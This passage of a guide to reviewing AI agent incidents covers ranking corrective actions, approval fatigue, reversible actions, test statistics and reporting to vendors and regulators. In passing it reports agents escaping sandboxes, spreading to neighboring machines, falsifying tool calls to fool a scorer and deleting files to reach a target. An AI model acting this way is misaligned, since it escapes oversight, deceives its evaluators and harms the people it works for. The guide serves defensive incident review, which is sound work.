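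### A fixed part or something to train?

One view is that a review should treat the model much as engineers treat a disk drive, as a part that will sometimes fail and that nobody at the review can change, so the systems around it have to make its failures harmless. Dhuri comes close to this view, concluding that a rules file expresses a wish and that "a gate decides what it gets." In Dhuri's tests, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps behind a gate, and the gate blocked every request. Because of a mistake in the test script, the study couldn't show whether the rules file itself reduced such attempts.

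The evidence on rules and model versions mostly supports designing around failure. Agents break some of their written rules, and Anthropic's newer models still do harm in its simulations. But the comparison with a disk drive depends on the failure rate being known and fairly stable. In Anthropic's sandbox scenario, the rate ranged from zero to 70 percent depending on the model, and a vendor may change the model without the deployer doing anything.

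Investigators who take this view can also stop too soon. If Anthropic had stopped at the operational failure it described in July, it might never have looked into Mythos 5's biased reasoning or learned that the model tries to escape its sandbox in ordinary software tasks.

The other view is that incidents are valuable evidence for training. Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well even when other safeguards fail. OpenAI plans to train its models against each kind of misbehavior it found and to set thresholds for intervening during training.

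The lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't prove that this works. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, and it attributes the improvement to training changes made independently of them. The incidents did help Anthropic diagnose the problem better. They led it to reconsider the practice tasks it had left out of Mythos 5 and to add a kind of test it had never run before release, a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. The incidents consist of only seven runs, which is enough to reveal a behavior, but a model trained narrowly on those runs might learn only to recognize that exercise.

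Deployers should generally plan as though the model will repeat the behavior, because they can't count on the vendor to retrain it in time. A written rule is enough where an occasional lapse is tolerable. For irreversible actions, deployers need a control that works even if the model ignores all its instructions. They should also record the model version behind each rule and control, since an update may make some unnecessary and others inadequate. A model vendor has less excuse for only containing the behavior, because it can change the training and all its other customers use the same model.

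## Choose corrective actions and track them until they are shown to work

A deployer that plans for the model to repeat its behavior needs corrective actions that work even when that happens. Hospitals have long had the same problem with human error. In 2001 the VA National Center for Patient Safety ranked corrective actions by strength, adapting a scheme that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

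### How hospitals rank corrective actions

The ranking is called the action hierarchy, and *RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide to incident reviews in healthcare, explains how to use it. An action is stronger if it relies less on people remembering to do a task correctly. Buying tubing with connectors that fit only the right device is a stronger action, because a tired nurse can't attach it to the wrong one. Having two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently is an intermediate action, and training, warnings and new policies are weaker ones.

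The guide recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action for every review. Training and policies are often necessary too, but they are rarely enough on their own, partly because trained staff leave and people forget even serious events.

Strong actions are rare. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier research, found that less than 7 percent of recommendations from healthcare investigations were strong. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* reports that this figure is based on 4,579 recommendations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covered 300 Australian investigations, in which 43 percent of recommendations were weak and 51 percent medium.

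Organizations also tend to take weaker actions than their staff propose. Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, examined 5,463 reports at a Finnish hospital. Staff proposed a strong action in 253 of them, but only 25 of those had a strong action on record. The most common recorded action was a talk with staff. Managers didn't have to record what they had done, so they may have taken some strong actions that the reports don't show.

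The hierarchy is only a rule of thumb based on engineering principles, and similar rankings differ in places. Valkonen and colleagues compared three, and simplifying a process counts as strong in one and medium in the other two. A high rank is a good reason to consider an action first, but the team still has to check whether it worked.

### Actions that nobody finishes

Many recommendations lead to no action. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, asked managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations. The managers reported action on 45 percent and none on 33 percent, and couldn't say what had happened to the other 22 percent. The hospital had no proper system for recording action on recommendations. Managers had often changed jobs since the investigation, and their successors had looked at the recommendations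 in only nine of 70 cases.

Seven of the recommendations needed help from outside the hospital, for instance from an authority or a drug company, and the hospital acted on only one of them. The sample is small, but fixes that depend on an AI vendor could easily be left undone too.

Corrective actions also often have an owner but no deadline. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of French hospital departments, found that 77 percent of 206 corrective actions had a named person in charge but only 26 percent had a deadline. *Accountability*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident response software, allows 15 days for high-priority actions after the most severe incidents and 30 days after incidents one level below.

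Finishing corrective actions can limit the damage from incidents years later. After one outage, Google spent several weeks adding checks to the automation that takes machines out of service. A similar incident three years later did far less damage, which Google credits to the earlier actions.

### The ranking applied to agents

For an agent, strength depends on how much the action relies on the model or a person making the right choice at the time.

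| Strength | Corrective action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Remove a tool the agent doesn't need, or give it a credential that cannot perform the harmful action. | Someone misconfigures the limit, or the agent has another route to the same result. |
| Intermediate | Require an approval that the agent cannot skip, or make the action reversible. | The approver doesn't look closely, or nobody notices the mistake in time to reverse it. |
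| Weaker | Add an instruction for the agent, or train the staff who use it. | The agent doesn't follow the instruction, or the staff forget. |

At PocketOS, a token that could not delete storage volumes would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent had inferred.

Approvals are hard to place in this ranking. They are much like double checks, in which one person does a calculation and another reviews it, and the National Patient Safety Foundation classifies double checks as a weaker action. But the harness can force the agent to wait for approval, which is a strong control, even though it can't make the approver think about the request.

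### When people approve by habit

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands overall. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

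The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more attentive. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible because auto mode would have let through most of the internal research model's attack.

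People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study in which people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Participants who had to review every action blocked about 60 percent of those that went beyond the task. They made only 18 decisions, the requests were in plain language, and seven deserved a refusal. Developers see far more prompts, and nearly all of them are harmless.

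Yan also tested standing rules, which participants set in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked about an action outside its task, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for participants without standing rules. The two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. But a review that settles on "ask first" postpones the decision, and if an action should never be allowed, the harness can block it without asking.

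Adding more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

The content of an approval request also matters. Most products show the approver a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People may give more thought to a request they can understand. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system called Caper that runs a command in a sandbox and records its effects on files and the network. An AI model then compares those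 effects with the task, and Caper undoes the command if the model blocks it.

A corrective action that adds an approval step should therefore state what the approver will see and how many requests to expect each day. The deployer can test the approval step as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that does nothing if someone approves it.

### Making actions reversible

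*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user had recovered, 40 percent described harm that could not be fully undone, and another 29 percent described harm that took substantial work to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a minor nuisance, so these shares are probably higher than in ordinary use.

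The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo those changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them in the staging area. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less often.

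An agent that made a mistake shouldn't be in charge of the recovery. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't notice and destroyed the files one by one as it tried to move them there. When the user asked it to reverse this, it searched for a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly recommends preparing for recovery outside the agent, with read-only backups, old versions of data and a log that records each operation before it takes effect.

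Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or sending an email that somebody has read. Others can be undone only for a while. If an agent deleted something on Friday night, a 48-hour window like Railway's would close before Monday morning. The window's length should depend on how long the organization takes to notice a mistake.

### When people switch off strict limits

A strong limit doesn't help if staff turn it off to get their work done. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fitted the work badly, for example by blocking test suites and software builds. When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to run it outside, and users who see this offer repeatedly may disable the sandbox altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

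The same pressure can weaken approvals. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Reviewers might record that a new approval step is in place while developers' settings skip it.

Narrow limits are more likely to stay in place. For example, an agent that only needs to read invoices can still do its job with a credential that doesn't let it change them. Before closing a corrective action that limits an agent, the team should run some of the agent's ordinary jobs to confirm that they still finish.

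### What the action register should record

An action register is the list a team uses to track its corrective actions. For agents, it needs a few fields that an ordinary task tracker lacks.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Factor addressed | The contributing factor that the action is supposed to remove or weaken |
| Action and strength | What will change, and whether it is stronger, intermediate or weaker |
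| Owner and deadline | One person with the authority and resources to get it done, and a date |
| Party able to make the change | The deployer, the product vendor, the model vendor or another supplier |
| Model and harness version | The versions on which the team tested the action |
| Regression test or direct check | What the team will run to see whether the action works |
| Closing criterion | The result that counts as success, written down before the test |
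| Reopening events | Changes after which the result may no longer hold |

The owner of a corrective action often can't make the change themselves. For example, an employee of the company deploying the agent may own a fix that only the vendor can make. That employee is then responsible for following up with the vendor and for protecting the company until the fix is made. The National Patient Safety Foundation advises against assigning an action to a committee, because then no individual is accountable for it.

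*Postmortem Action Items*, a 2017 article in the magazine *;login:*, says every postmortem needs actions to limit the harm of future incidents as well as actions to prevent them. Filling in the factor for each action makes it easy to see whether the list covers only prevention.

The National Patient Safety Foundation also distinguishes process measures, which confirm that somebody carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it helped. A hospital that wants staff to clean their hands more often can observe 100 patient encounters to see whether they do, or it can check whether infections fall. For an agent, confirming that a rule was added is a process measure, and the rate at which the agent repeats the failure is an outcome measure.

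ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for healthcare risk managers, recommends holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days and continuing checks for 12 to 18 months. Those periods suit hospital procedures, but an agent may change models several times in 18 months. The organization should reopen the affected actions as soon as the agent gets a new model, harness, system prompt or tool.

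### How many clean runs are enough

tianpan.co proposes that an action for an agent failure should aim for a lower failure rate on a named test, since no single change will bring the rate to zero. That is right, but the post also suggests closing the action once the test suite, including the new case, has a "green run". If the agent fails 2 percent of the time, a single run will be clean 98 percent of the time even if nobody has fixed anything.

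If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 2 percent failure rate has about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of 50 clean runs in a row even if nothing was fixed. The team needs 149 clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent.

| Failure rate the team wants to rule out | Clean runs needed (95 percent confidence) |
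|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

With no failures in *n* runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so fifty clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 6 percent. The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *np* is about 3.

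The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agent tests to "flaky" software tests, which can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed. Programmers often rerun flaky tests. If a team reruns its 50-run test until it gets a set with no failures, an agent with a 2 percent failure rate has about a 74 percent chance of passing within three attempts. A team can plan to tolerate one failure, but it then needs 236 runs to rule out the same 2 percent rate.

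Some tests check whether an agent's success rate meets a threshold, instead of looking for a rare failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three possible results for these tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85 percent of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 percent, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the low end of the range is just above 85 percent and the agent passes. After an inconclusive result, the action stays open and the team can plan a larger test.

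Replays can reduce the number of runs these tests need. Suppose one job in 100 reaches the situation that caused the incident, and the agent used to do harm in most of those cases. If the team tested whole jobs, about 99 in 100 would never reach that situation. If the team instead starts 59 replays from it and none causes harm, the rate of harm there is probably below 5 percent, which implies fewer than one harmful run in 2,000 jobs. This works only if the one-in-100 estimate is right and the replayed situation resembles those that other jobs reach.

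The runs also have to vary, because a team that replays one transcript 149 times learns little about slightly different ones.

### Why a clean test can mislead

The team can usually check a permission directly by using the agent's credential to send the forbidden request to a test record and seeing whether the system refuses it. One refusal is enough for that request, because the system applies the same rule every time until someone changes it. The team should also try other routes to the same result. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, limits on an agent's built-in tools didn't cover the shell commands it could use instead.

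A control that relies on a model has to be sampled, just like the agent's own behavior. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences so that a user's rules can apply to them. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

Sampling works only if the tests resemble real use, and they may not. Anthropic's standard pre-release testing now includes three scenarios based on recent incidents. But Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task or unclear permission, so it can't infer failure rates in ordinary work from those scenarios.

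A model can also pass one test and fail a similar one. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Opus 5 held back every time. Opus 5 almost never held back when put at the point where the internal research model had started on neighboring machines. Each test covered only the next turn, but a team that had run just the first test would have been far too confident.

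People who can see the test cases may fix only those cases. Anthropic addressed this when it improved auto mode with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one would have caught. A deployer can do the same by asking a colleague to write a few test cases and keep them from whoever is working on the fix.

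The final check is how the agent performs in real work. The 3/*n* rule applies there too, but only to failures that somebody would notice. If the agent completes 1,000 relevant jobs with no known failure, the rate of noticed failures is probably below 0.3 percent. If people notice only half of the failures, the limit on the total failure rate is about 0.6 percent.

### A complete register for a misdirected payment

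Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent is cleaning up supplier records. It merges the records of two suppliers with nearly identical names, and the merged record keeps the wrong bank account. The next day the company pays $84,000 to the wrong supplier. A clerk had approved the merge on a screen that showed only "Merge 2 duplicate records?" In 20 replays from the point where the agent found the two records, it proposed the merge 11 times.

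The register below shows the position 45 days after the incident.

| Field | Limit the credential | Delay payments | Improve the approval screen | Check tax numbers | Make merges reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor addressed | The agent could change bank details, which its task didn't require. | The company paid into changed accounts at once. | The clerk couldn't see that the accounts differed. | The agent treated similar names as proof of a duplicate. | The accounting software can't undo a merge. |
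| Action and strength | Block changes to bank details, including through merges. The agent can only propose those. Stronger. | Wait five working days before paying into a changed account. Intermediate. | Show both records with the differences highlighted. Intermediate. | Show the agent tax numbers and tell it to compare them. Weaker. | Add a way to restore merged records. Intermediate. |
| Owner and deadline | Dana Ruiz, day 2 | Tom Okafor, day 7 | Lena Fischer, day 30 | Sam Keller, day 100 | Dana Ruiz, day 120 |
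| Party able to make the change | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Accounting software vendor |
| Model and harness version | Any model or harness; accounting software 12.3 | Any model or harness; accounting software 12.3 | Harness 5.1 | Model 4.2, harness 5.1 | Any model or harness; needs a new software version |
| Regression test or direct check | Try to change a test supplier's account, directly and through a merge. | Change a test account and start a payment run. | Mix 30 wrong merges into the clerks' normal work, with nothing carried out if they approve. | Run 15 misleading pairs ten times each, with five pairs kept from Keller. | Merge and restore two test suppliers. |
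| Closing criterion | The software refuses both, and 50 ordinary jobs still finish. | The payment waits five working days. | Clerks reject all 30. | No wrong proposals in 150 runs or in the next 60 days of real work. | Both records return with their original details. |
| Reopening events | A new credential, changed permissions or a software update | A software update, or anyone skipping the delay | A new screen, or twice as many requests a day | A new model, harness, prompt or tool, or any wrong proposal | A software update |
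| Status | Closed on day 2 | Closed on day 6 | Open: clerks approved one of the first 14 wrong merges. | Open: all 150 runs were clean, and 20 of the 60 days have passed. | Waiting: the vendor has promised a fix by day 110. |

The approval screen has already failed its criterion, so Fischer has to change it or conclude that clerks can't do this check reliably. Even rejecting all 30 wrong merges would have shown only that clerks miss fewer than about 10 percent. The company can tolerate that miss rate because the payment delay gives it another chance to catch a mistake.

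On day 50 the model vendor replaces version 4.2 with 4.3, which reopens the tax number action. Keller repeats the 150 runs, and the agent proposes four wrong merges. All four involve the same pair, two branches of one company that have different tax numbers. The error rate is under 3 percent overall, but four in ten for that pair. Keller changes the software to reject any proposed merge in which the tax numbers differ, so the agent no longer has to compare them. The credential limit doesn't depend on the model, so it still prevents the agent from changing a bank account while Keller works on this.

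Ruiz can't write the vendor's code, but she has the company save a copy of its supplier records every night so that staff can undo a bad merge by hand. If the vendor hasn't delivered a working fix by day 120, she will turn off the agent's ability to merge records.

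## Report findings to vendors, regulators and other users

The wholesaler in the payment example couldn't make merges reversible, because only the vendor could change the accounting software. To get such a fix, a deployer has to give the right company enough detail to find the run, reproduce the failure and decide what to change.

### Choose who receives the finding

Each finding should go to the company that can make the needed change. The PocketOS deletion called for three reports. The report to Railway would cover how a token made for managing domains had immediately deleted a volume. The report to Cursor would cover the missing approval, and the report to Anthropic would cover the part of the transcript where Claude wrongly treated the volume as safe to delete. If PocketOS had sent all three companies one long complaint, each could have read it as mainly about the other two.

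Many deployers buy an agent from a product vendor and have no contract with the model vendor. The product vendor sends requests to the model under its own account, so the model vendor may not be able to find the run from the information the deployer has. In that case, the deployer should report the finding to the product vendor, ask it to add its request identifiers and forward the report to the model vendor, and ask for confirmation that it did.

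If it isn't clear whether the model or the harness is at fault, the deployer can replay the same input through the model vendor's API, without the product's harness. If the harmful action is just as common there, the model vendor should get a report. If it almost disappears, the harness or its system prompt probably contributed. The model vendor and the harness vendor may both need a report, since a good harness would catch some of the model's mistakes.

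Sometimes an incident involves another company. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Neither company had known that the environments had an open internet connection, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic notified Irregular on the same day as it notified the affected organizations. It also sent technical details to the staff of PyPI, whose automatic checks had already removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to start, because repairs shouldn't wait until the companies agree on how to divide the blame.

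### What a useful report holds

A report to a vendor should open with the exact versions of the model and harness and the request identifiers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs attach an identifier to each response, which lets the vendor's staff look up a request without guessing from when it was sent. The deployer should send these details quickly, before the vendor deletes its logs. If the vendor stores nothing under its agreement with the deployer, its staff may not be able to find the request from the identifier, and the deployer has to attach the input and output.

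Few engineers will read a transcript of 2,000 actions, so the deployer should shorten it. The deployer should keep the full system prompt and tool definitions, along with every step that bears on the harmful action, and mark each cut. It should then replay the shortened version. If the failure becomes much rarer, the deployer has probably cut something that mattered.

The report also needs to state what the agent should have done. Otherwise the vendor can reasonably answer that the agent was following its instructions. Finally, the report should include questions that the vendor can answer with a yes or no, such as "Can you reproduce this from the attached input?", because a request like "Please investigate" may get only an acknowledgment.

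### A model report

The report below uses the invented case of the agent that deleted signed contracts while clearing disk space. The team has now also tried giving the agent permission to stop.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | While clearing disk space, the agent deleted a folder of signed customer contracts. It did so again in 16 of 20 replays. |
| Versions | Model 3.4, harness 2.8, temperature 1.0. The company had changed none of these in the previous 30 days. |
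| Request identifiers | Attached for the four model calls around the deletion, March 3, 09:14:07 to 09:14:52 UTC. |
| Setup | The standing instructions define the task as unfinished until the disk is less than 80 percent full. The agent could delete any file on the server. |
| Shortened transcript | The agent clears the caches, which brings the disk to 83 percent. It lists the folder "export-tmp" and sees 212 PDF files. It deletes the folder and reports success at 78 percent. The full system prompt and tool definitions are attached. This version led to the deletion in 15 of 20 replays. |
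| Replay rates | Unchanged: 16 of 20. Folder renamed "signed-contracts": 15 of 20. Disk target removed: 3 of 20. Target kept, with permission to stop and report failure: 4 of 20. |
| Expected behavior | Stop at 83 percent, list the remaining large folders and ask which ones it may delete. |
| Harm | The company lost 212 contracts, restored 198 from a backup and had to ask customers for the other 14. |
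| Action so far | The agent can now delete files only in cache folders, and its instructions allow it to stop. |
| Answer wanted by March 20 | Can you reproduce the deletion? Did you change how you serve model 3.4 between February 1 and March 3? Have other customers reported deletions made to reach a numerical target? Do you plan to change this behavior, and in which version? |
| Confidentiality | The vendor may share the summary and replay rates with other customers, but not the attached files. |

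The agent's explanation was that the folder's name made its contents look temporary, but the report leaves this out because renaming the folder barely changed the result. The report gives replay counts instead of a general failure rate because all the replays start from one point in one job. The company has already found a fix that seems to work for its own agent, but it should still tell the vendor about the problem because other customers probably set numerical targets too.

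### What vendors can see for themselves

Vendors can know less about a failure than their customers assume. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic that September, describes how hard the faults were to separate. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, then 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that interfered with how the model picked its next word.

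Because the faults overlapped, users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests tended to go there too, so some customers had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's standard tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

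Customers have good reason to want those privacy controls, but with them in place, a deployer that submits a failing run may be giving engineers evidence they couldn't otherwise see. The case also shows why the model report includes a question about serving. Anthropic had not replaced the models, so a customer who checked only the version would have found no change.

### Security flaws and behavior flaws

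By convention, whoever finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and then one or both publish the details. The flaw usually gets a public CVE number so other customers can check whether their version is affected. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, a day after discovering that its package store had been compromised.

No such route existed for reporting the agents' behavior, even inside OpenAI, where the early sightings of the message board did not reach the people responding in July.

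A flaw in an agent's behavior is harder to confirm and fix than a software flaw. JFrog could confirm a software flaw by sending the right request, and a corrected version would fix it for every customer who installed it. A behavior may appear in only some of the replays, and the vendor may dispute whether it is a flaw. Retraining can take months and change other behavior. Behaviors such as deleting files to reach a target also have no standard identifier, so other customers can't easily find out that the problem is known.

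Publishing a security flaw before the fix is ready helps attackers, and so does publishing a hidden instruction that reliably hijacks an agent. But an attacker gains little from learning that an agent sometimes deletes files without being asked, while other deployers could restrict their agents that day. It therefore makes sense to publish such a finding, with a workaround, much sooner than a security flaw.

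### Bounties and proposals for reporting flaws

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have mostly excluded agent failures that involve no attacker. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules excluded the content of model responses and directed people to a feedback form. Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025 that pays for attacks that manipulate an AI system into taking an unauthorized action, but it left jailbreaks and alignment problems to in-product feedback. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards across many subjects. An agent that deletes contracts without an attacker's involvement fits none of these programs well. The rules change often, so a deployer should check the current scope, but it will usually have to report such an incident through customer support or its account manager.

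Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who submit reports. They also want vendors to run disclosure programs that accept reports of more than security flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Finally, they propose a shared body to pass each report to every company it may concern, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

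The proposals are mainly for researchers who look for flaws. A deployer usually finds one by accident, and its evidence contains a lot of customer data. The standard form and the shared body would still help deployers, and so would legal protection, because replaying an attack may breach a vendor's terms of use. Progress on a common format has been slow. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still considered the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and proposed their own reporting template.

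### Contract terms to settle before an incident

A deployer has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. These are the terms that matter most to a later review, with fallbacks for customers too small to negotiate.

| Term | What to ask for | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new model versions, retirements and changes to the harness or main system prompt, and prompt notice of serving faults | Choose a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and run regression tests on a schedule. |
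| Log access | Export of full transcripts, and a stop on deletion once the customer reports an incident | Record every input, output and tool call in the company's own systems. |
| Response times | An acknowledgment within one working day if harm is continuing, and a technical answer within ten | Set a date after which the company will restrict the agent whether or not the vendor has answered. |
| Replays | Access to the model version for 90 days after a report, even if the vendor retires it | Run the important replays in the first week. |
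| Confidentiality | The right to share findings with affected people, regulators, other customers and incident databases | Publish what happened on the company's side, including the harm and the workaround. |

Confidentiality may be the contract term that matters most to other organizations. United Airlines warned only its own pilots about the approach on which TWA Flight 514 later crashed, because it had no channel to other airlines. A vendor whose contract forbids customers from discussing an agent's failures would be creating the same problem deliberately. The vendor can fairly ask for time to fix a security flaw and for protection of its trade secrets, but neither requires customers to stay silent about the harm.

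Vendors can also write the lessons of an incident into their terms with others. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to verifying before each evaluation that the environment has only the network access it should, confirming that each challenge has a solution, and monitoring runs as they happen. Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Anthropic included this rule because the prompts behind its own incidents contained a false statement about internet access.

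### Legal duties and when they apply

The new AI laws put most reporting duties on the companies that develop AI systems, so a deployer often has no AI-specific duty, but older laws may still require it to report. For example, EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, whether a person or an agent caused it.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | In force |
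|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, infringement of fundamental rights duties, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same incidents, first to the provider and then to the authorities | Immediately | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
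| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from access to model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

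The New York deadline and start date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. None of the three state laws requires an ordinary business to report its agent's mistakes, but California accepts reports from the public, so a deployer can submit one voluntarily.

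Article 73 of the EU's AI Act probably requires few companies to report anything yet, though a company should get legal advice before relying on that reading. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists it as in force from August 2, 2026. But the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, changed the dates on which the Act applies. The current wording in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays nearly all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of their providers and deployers.

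According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delayed rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. They include the six-month minimum for keeping logs. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Since August 2025, vendors of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

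A business that builds its own hiring agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. When it runs a review, its duties as a provider require it to tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Copying records before a repair serves the same purpose, but this duty is legally binding.

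The deadlines are short compared with the time most reviews take. Under the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex, a company may send an incomplete first report and a complete one later. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a report template to help providers prepare. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the template has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves firm conclusions about root causes to the final report. That suits an agent incident, where the first explanation can turn out to be wrong.

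### What the laws leave out

The EU definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened, not near misses. The California definition, which New York adopted, includes one kind of event that needn't cause harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

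The Hugging Face breach shows how much that wording leaves open to interpretation. The breach plausibly meets the deception part of the definition, because agents falsified tool calls to fool a scorer and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deceiving OpenAI. But California defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A company could reasonably conclude that small falsified tests did not raise that risk enough to qualify. The sightings in May and June, which would have been the most useful to learn from, are even less likely to qualify.

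Some researchers want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that the main objection is the added work for companies and for authorities who may have to read the reports by hand. Supporters answer that events that look trivial individually can be serious in aggregate. A confidential system for near misses, like the one NASA runs for aviation, would probably work better than short legal deadlines, since its purpose is to collect patterns rather than respond to emergencies.

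Organizations can already publish their near misses. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits, then probed its systems in May without reaching internal data. METR believed the attackers had accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and increased its spending on security.

### Incident databases

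Public databases collect some of the events that the laws don't cover. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged near harm. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in reputable news media and defines them as events that caused actual harm.

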